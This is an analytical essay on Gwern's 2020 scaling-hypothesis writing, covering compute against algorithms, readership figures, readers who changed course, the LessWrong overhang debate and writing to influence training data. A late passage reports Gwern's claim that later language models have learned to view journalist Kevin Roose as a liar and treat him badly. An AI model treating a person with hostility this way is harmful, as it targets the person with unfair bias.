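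OpenAI's chief scientist now holds a view close to Gwern's. In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Pachocki (2026) writes that modern AI methods mostly harness intelligence that comes from training a predictor on a very large amount of data. But the scaling laws still don't let anyone predict which abilities will arrive at which level of error. The AI-risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked about OpenAI's graph that nobody had predicted this. Gwern never claimed to know, and in 2020 he complained that almost no researcher would even go on record with a guess.

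### Compute against algorithms

Jared Kaplan, who led the 2020 work on scaling laws and is now Anthropic's chief science officer, offers the best challenge to Gwern's emphasis on compute. He writes that algorithmic progress has dominated the recent growth in capabilities.

Outside estimates suggest he is right. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) cites the standard estimate that the compute needed to reach a given ability fell about threefold a year from 2012 to 2023. If that rate had continued, each operation in late 2026 would achieve as much as about 1,300 did in May 2020. Most Claude models, by comparison, used at most 320 times as many operations as GPT-3. The true rate may well be higher. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) puts it at about sixfold a year, and MIRI estimates 16- to 60-fold for 2023–2025, though only for matching abilities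 that other models already had.

Gwern had expected some of this. In 2020 he wrote that improvements would make larger models cheaper, and he assumed that the cost of a given level of performance would halve every 16 months, or fall about 1.7-fold a year. He greatly underestimated the fall in cost, even though his figure included cheaper hardware.

Branwen gave a good reply in his 2024 interview, two years before Kaplan's article. He said that "compute comes first" because researchers find good algorithms largely by trial and error, which requires compute. Many correct ideas failed in the past because nobody could test them at a useful size. His example is the ResNet, a design for very deep networks. He says someone had published the idea in 1988, but at such a small scale that it was forgotten until 2015.

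Many better algorithms also give large gains only in large models. *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) illustrates this with invented numbers. In its example, a mixture of experts might save 10% of the compute in a small training run but 75% in a run 100,000 times larger. The Transformer's advantage over older networks also grows with scale. Some of the gains that researchers credit to algorithms would therefore have been small or absent without the growth in compute.

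Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, build this link into a forecasting model in which spending on compute contributes to algorithmic progress. Because they assume the link, their model can't show how strong it is. *My picture of the present in AI* estimates that algorithms account for perhaps 60% to 80% of progress, and counts compute for experiments among the things that produce those algorithms. Kaplan calls compute "perhaps the most important resource" for AI research.

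Both men can be right, because Anthropic's figure covers the training of its released models but not the experiments behind them. In his reply, though, Gwern defends a different claim from the one in his essay. In 2020 he contrasted OpenAI, which bet on making simple networks larger, with DeepMind, which he said valued compute as "a more powerful tool with which to hunt for the right algorithms". His 2024 argument is close to the position he attributed to DeepMind. The main difference is that he had expected DeepMind to look for separate algorithms for each part of a mind, while the most successful algorithms since then have mostly been general improvements to training large networks.

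## How far the essays influenced thinking about AI scaling

Gwern's writing on scaling had a modest but steady readership, and it persuaded at least one researcher who later helped build Google's Gemini models. There is much less reason to think it changed what AI companies did. OpenAI had already trained GPT-3 when Gwern wrote about it, and some of the people who worked on it had believed in scaling for years.

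### Readership

"The Scaling Hypothesis" first appeared as part of Gwern's newsletter for May 2020. The half-yearly reviews in *Gwern.net Website Traffic* give these figures for the essay, for "GPT-3 Creative Fiction" (a collection of stories and poems that Gwern got the model to write) and for the newsletter:

| Half-year | Views of scaling essay | Views of GPT-3 fiction | Newsletter subscribers at end |
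|---|---|---|---|
| 2020, first | 16,877 | 15,739 | 5,849 |
| 2020, second | 16,167 | 156,716 | 7,323 |
| 2021, first | not in top ten | 35,309 | 8,308 |
| 2021, second | not in top ten | 22,464 | 9,160 |
| 2022, first | 14,618 | 18,935 | 10,041 |
| 2022, second | 8,750 | 18,545 | about 10,905 |
| 2023, first | 12,672 | 14,713 | about 11,720 |

The essay's first view count is better than it looks, because the page had been up for only about five weeks. Even so, Gwern's list of improvements in ordinary life drew 48,178 views in the same half-year. In late 2020 the GPT-3 fiction drew almost ten times as many views as the essay. Evidently, far more people wanted to see what the model could do than to read about why it worked. But the fiction lost most of its audience as GPT-3 aged, and by 2023 the two pages drew nearly the same number of views.

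The newsletter doubled its subscribers in three years, but the essay probably contributed little to that growth. The newsletter gained 1,502 subscribers in the first half of 2020, mostly before the essay came out, and 1,474 in the second half. It kept growing during the long gap in issues that began in mid-2021. Gwern credited the growth to links from popular writers such as Dominic Cummings, a former adviser to the British prime minister, and to Substack's recommendation feature.

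Gwern also runs r/mlscaling, a Reddit forum for research on scaling, where he first posted his 2022 follow-up to the essay.

None of these numbers show who was reading. Very few people in 2020 could have ordered a training run larger than GPT-3's, and one of them reading the essay would have mattered more than another 10,000 views.

### Readers who changed course

The best evidence that the essay changed anyone's mind comes from Sholto Douglas, who was working at Google when Patel interviewed him in *Sholto Douglas & Trenton Bricken*. Douglas had studied robotics, failed to get into the graduate programs he wanted and gone to work for the consultancy McKinsey. He did his own research at night and on weekends, at first largely on robots. Then he read Gwern's essay and became "completely scaling-pilled". He concluded that the way to solve robotics was to scale up large multimodal models, which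 handle several kinds of data, such as images and text.

Douglas got a grant of computing time from Google and started asking questions online about how to train such models efficiently. James Bradbury, then at Google, thought he already knew everyone asking those questions, so he contacted Douglas. Google hired Douglas as a kind of experiment in pairing an enthusiastic outsider with very good engineers. Noam Brown, another AI researcher, later described Douglas as one of the most important people behind Gemini's success.

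Douglas's account is good testimony because he says what he was working on before, what he read and what he did next. It doesn't show that he would have missed scaling without Gwern, since he was reading papers obsessively every night and would probably have reached the same view within a year or two. Patel remarks in the same conversation that people see much more luck in their own careers than in anyone else's.

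Patel makes a much broader claim when he introduces Gwern on the Dwarkesh Podcast, saying that Gwern has "deeply influenced the people building AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Patel knows many of those people, which gives his opinion some weight, but he was introducing a guest he admired and didn't name anyone Gwern had influenced. Gwern describes his role more modestly, writing that he agreed to the interview partly to get "my small part of the story on the record".

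### The overhang debate

In July 2020 Andy Jones, a machine-learning researcher in London, posted *Are We in an AI Overhang?* on LessWrong, a forum popular with people who worry about AI risk. Jones warned that companies might already be able to build far more powerful systems without realizing it, and estimated that GPT-3 had cost about $5 million in compute and perhaps $10 million in labor. Google, Amazon and Microsoft were each spending about $20 billion a year on research and development, so any of them could have paid for a model 100 times larger. Jones expected GPT-3 to set off such projects within months.

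One commenter on *Are we in an AI overhang?* was puzzled that Google and DeepMind hadn't already trained such large models, since Google had invented the Transformer and neither company was stupid. The commenter wondered whether they had done so in secret or had met some technical obstacle. Gwern replied that they lacked OpenAI's conviction, and that OpenAI had less to lose because it could never have beaten DeepMind using DeepMind's own methods.

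The moderator who chose Jones's post for LessWrong's curated list singled out Gwern's comment for helping to map the field, though not completely. Another participant, apparently Jones, said that Gwern's comments had prompted a comparison between theories of AI and failed theories in physics. The same person said that "AI anxiety" first appeared in their diary on June 3, alongside a link to Gwern's May newsletter.

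Nine months later, Jones called the post "shrill". Nobody had announced a model trained with anything like 100 times GPT-3's compute, and persuading the people with the budgets was apparently much harder than Jones had thought, though Jones was "not unhappy about this". Jones had dropped everything after GPT-3 to move into AI safety and had assumed this reaction was fairly typical, but it was an outlier. Jones didn't know of anyone else who had done the same, even in circles where people should have been primed to. Douglas may be atypical too, because readers who carried on with their work as before don't get asked about it on podcasts.

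Douglas mentions an Andy Jones at Anthropic, whose paper on scaling laws in board games made both Anthropic and OpenAI want to hire him. This is probably the same person. If so, a second early reader of Gwern ended up at a leading AI company, though Jones said GPT-3 itself led him to change careers.

Some participants worried that Gwern's comment would do harm. When one of them offered to share it on Reddit and Hacker News, another wasn't sure it should get much attention, because it was "essentially a persuasive essay" for competing with OpenAI. Someone answered that technology executives hardly needed help to wonder why a competitor had something they didn't. OpenAI had also given them much stronger evidence by letting outside programmers use GPT-3. Another reply pointed out that executives might have the thought without acting on it, just as carmakers had known for years that electric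 cars were the future but had been slow to switch. The moderator considered a similar risk for Jones's post and decided it was small.

Events since then mostly support the people who weren't worried, since the argument was freely available for months and the big companies didn't rush to act on it. The benefits look equally limited, though. Of the two readers whose change of direction we know something about, one went into AI safety and the other went to work on improving Google's models.

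### What the companies would have done anyway

Gwern wrote his essay in response to GPT-3 and to the scaling laws that Kaplan and his colleagues had published in January 2020, so it can't have caused either. It could only have affected OpenAI's later decisions, and OpenAI already had better evidence for scaling than he did.

Gwern also didn't claim to have thought of the idea. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that he first came across it in the mid-2000s in the work of the roboticist Hans Moravec and the futurist Ray Kurzweil. They argued that once computers were powerful enough, researchers would find the right design for a neural network. Gwern found this ludicrous because he thought algorithms needed deep insight, and he didn't see how buying a lot of computers could produce it.

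In the *Are we in an AI overhang?* discussion, Gwern explained that Moravec assumed nobody would give AI researchers a supercomputer until AI had already proved itself, so progress would have to wait until a graduate student could buy enough computing power for about $1,000. Extrapolating from around 1998, Moravec expected computers suitable for humanlike robots in the 2020s. Gwern also considers the assumption about graduate students correct, and cites AlexNet, the image-recognition network that won over much of the field in 2012.

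Shane Legg, who later co-founded DeepMind, updated these extrapolations on his blog. By Gwern's account, Legg predicted the first generalist system around 2019, somewhat humanlike agents around 2025 and AGI by 2030. Gwern followed the posts but stayed skeptical, then gradually changed his mind during the 2010s as networks, datasets and the number of graphics chips used for training grew and results improved. He recalls that almost nobody seemed to notice the trend, except perhaps a few people such as Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks. In 2017 researchers at Baidu published a paper on scaling laws that Gwern thinks should have been the most important of the year, but most people were too busy discussing Transformers and DeepMind's game-playing systems to pay attention.

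Two of Gwern's forerunners helped found the two leading AI laboratories of 2020. He also names Dario Amodei, who led the GPT-3 project and later co-founded Anthropic, among those who were right about AI. None of them needed Gwern's essays to learn about scaling.

Gwern's influence on DeepMind and Google Brain is less clear. He could have helped persuade them to turn toward scaling between 2020 and 2022, but OpenAI's success with GPT-3 is enough to explain the change. When someone on LessWrong asked him about it, he attributed it to how well scaling had worked, and noted that DeepMind had apparently started on Gopher, its first very large language model, fairly soon after GPT-3.

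Even a small effect on when companies scaled up could still have mattered. In August 2020 a commenter told Gwern that other companies would scale up anyway, one paper at a time, because larger models plainly worked better. On this view, OpenAI gained a few years at most from its belief in scaling. Gwern answered that a few years is decisive if you care about who builds AGI first. By that standard, an essay that led one company to scale up six months earlier would have been very influential. Gwern's essays may have done this, but he has never pointed to a company that changed its plans because of him.

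The better case for Gwern's influence is that he spread the view outside the laboratories when many people were dismissing GPT-3. In *Scaling Hypothesis Revisited*, he recalls that the GPT-3 paper met with "no fanfare and much scoffing" about the waste of training such a large model for moderate gains on tests. A LessWrong post by nostalgebraist, who later wrote the critique of scaling discussed above, was titled "GPT-3: A Disappointing Paper". Gwern told the Dwarkesh Podcast that people on Twitter were saying GPT-3 proved how badly scaling worked, which made him so angry that he "had to write all this up".

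He did write it up quickly and at length, when few others outside OpenAI were making the argument in public. But his reviews of the site's traffic suggest that most people were convinced by examples of GPT-3's output instead. In *Gwern.net Website Traffic*, he writes that GPT-3 got the attention it deserved only after OpenAI opened access in June 2020 and people discovered "shocking examples" for themselves, and that GPT-3 and the scaling hypothesis had become normal by the first half of 2021. If examples were what convinced most people, his GPT-3 fiction may have changed more minds than the essay, since it had far more readers while opinion was shifting.

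### Writing for language models

Gwern has since argued that writing can influence AI more directly, because anything people write online may end up in models' training data. He told the Dwarkesh Podcast that to write is to vote on the future of the "Shoggoth", a nickname for the alien thing behind a chatbot's friendly manner, and that text is one of the few things that can affect it because it consists of "tokens it has to predict". In his view, a value or preference that nobody has written down doesn't exist for the model. He thinks anyone without a key role or a job at a leading AI company has almost no other influence.

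He also sees writing as a way to preserve something of oneself. Future AI systems should be able to work out a person's stable traits from almost any large body of their writing, but not how they felt on a particular day or what they thought of some movie, unless they recorded it. So he tries to write more about preferences, judgments and memories, since "the AI cannot eat ice cream for you", and less about things that an AI could work out later without him.

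His main example is Kevin Roose, a *New York Times* journalist who in 2023 published a disturbing conversation with Sydney, a persona of Microsoft's Bing chatbot. Gwern says that later language models, including ones from other companies, have picked up the idea that Roose is a liar who invades people's privacy, and treat him badly as a result. He suggests that writers can use the same effect to their advantage by presenting themselves as they would like models to represent them.

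The example supports only part of the argument. Roose's conversation was international news, and thousands of other people wrote about it. A model could easily learn about Roose from that coverage and still learn almost nothing from one person's essays. The later training that gives a model its character may also remove much of what any single writer contributed.

Gwern is a better test case than most people, because he has published millions of words in a distinctive style over 16 years and other people discuss him online. Patel asked him whether an AI could write a Gwern-quality essay in two or three years. Gwern said he had ideas for making this possible, perhaps even without AGI, by combining everything he has written, since it already contains most of the material for many potential essays. But that would mean deliberately giving a model his collected works, so we wouldn't learn whether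 ordinary models already contain a "Gwern" character.

If a model could imitate Gwern on request, that would show it had learned from his writing. To test his larger claim, that writers can shape how models treat everyone else, someone would have to train two models that differ only in whether their training data includes his pages, then compare how they behave with people who have never heard of him.
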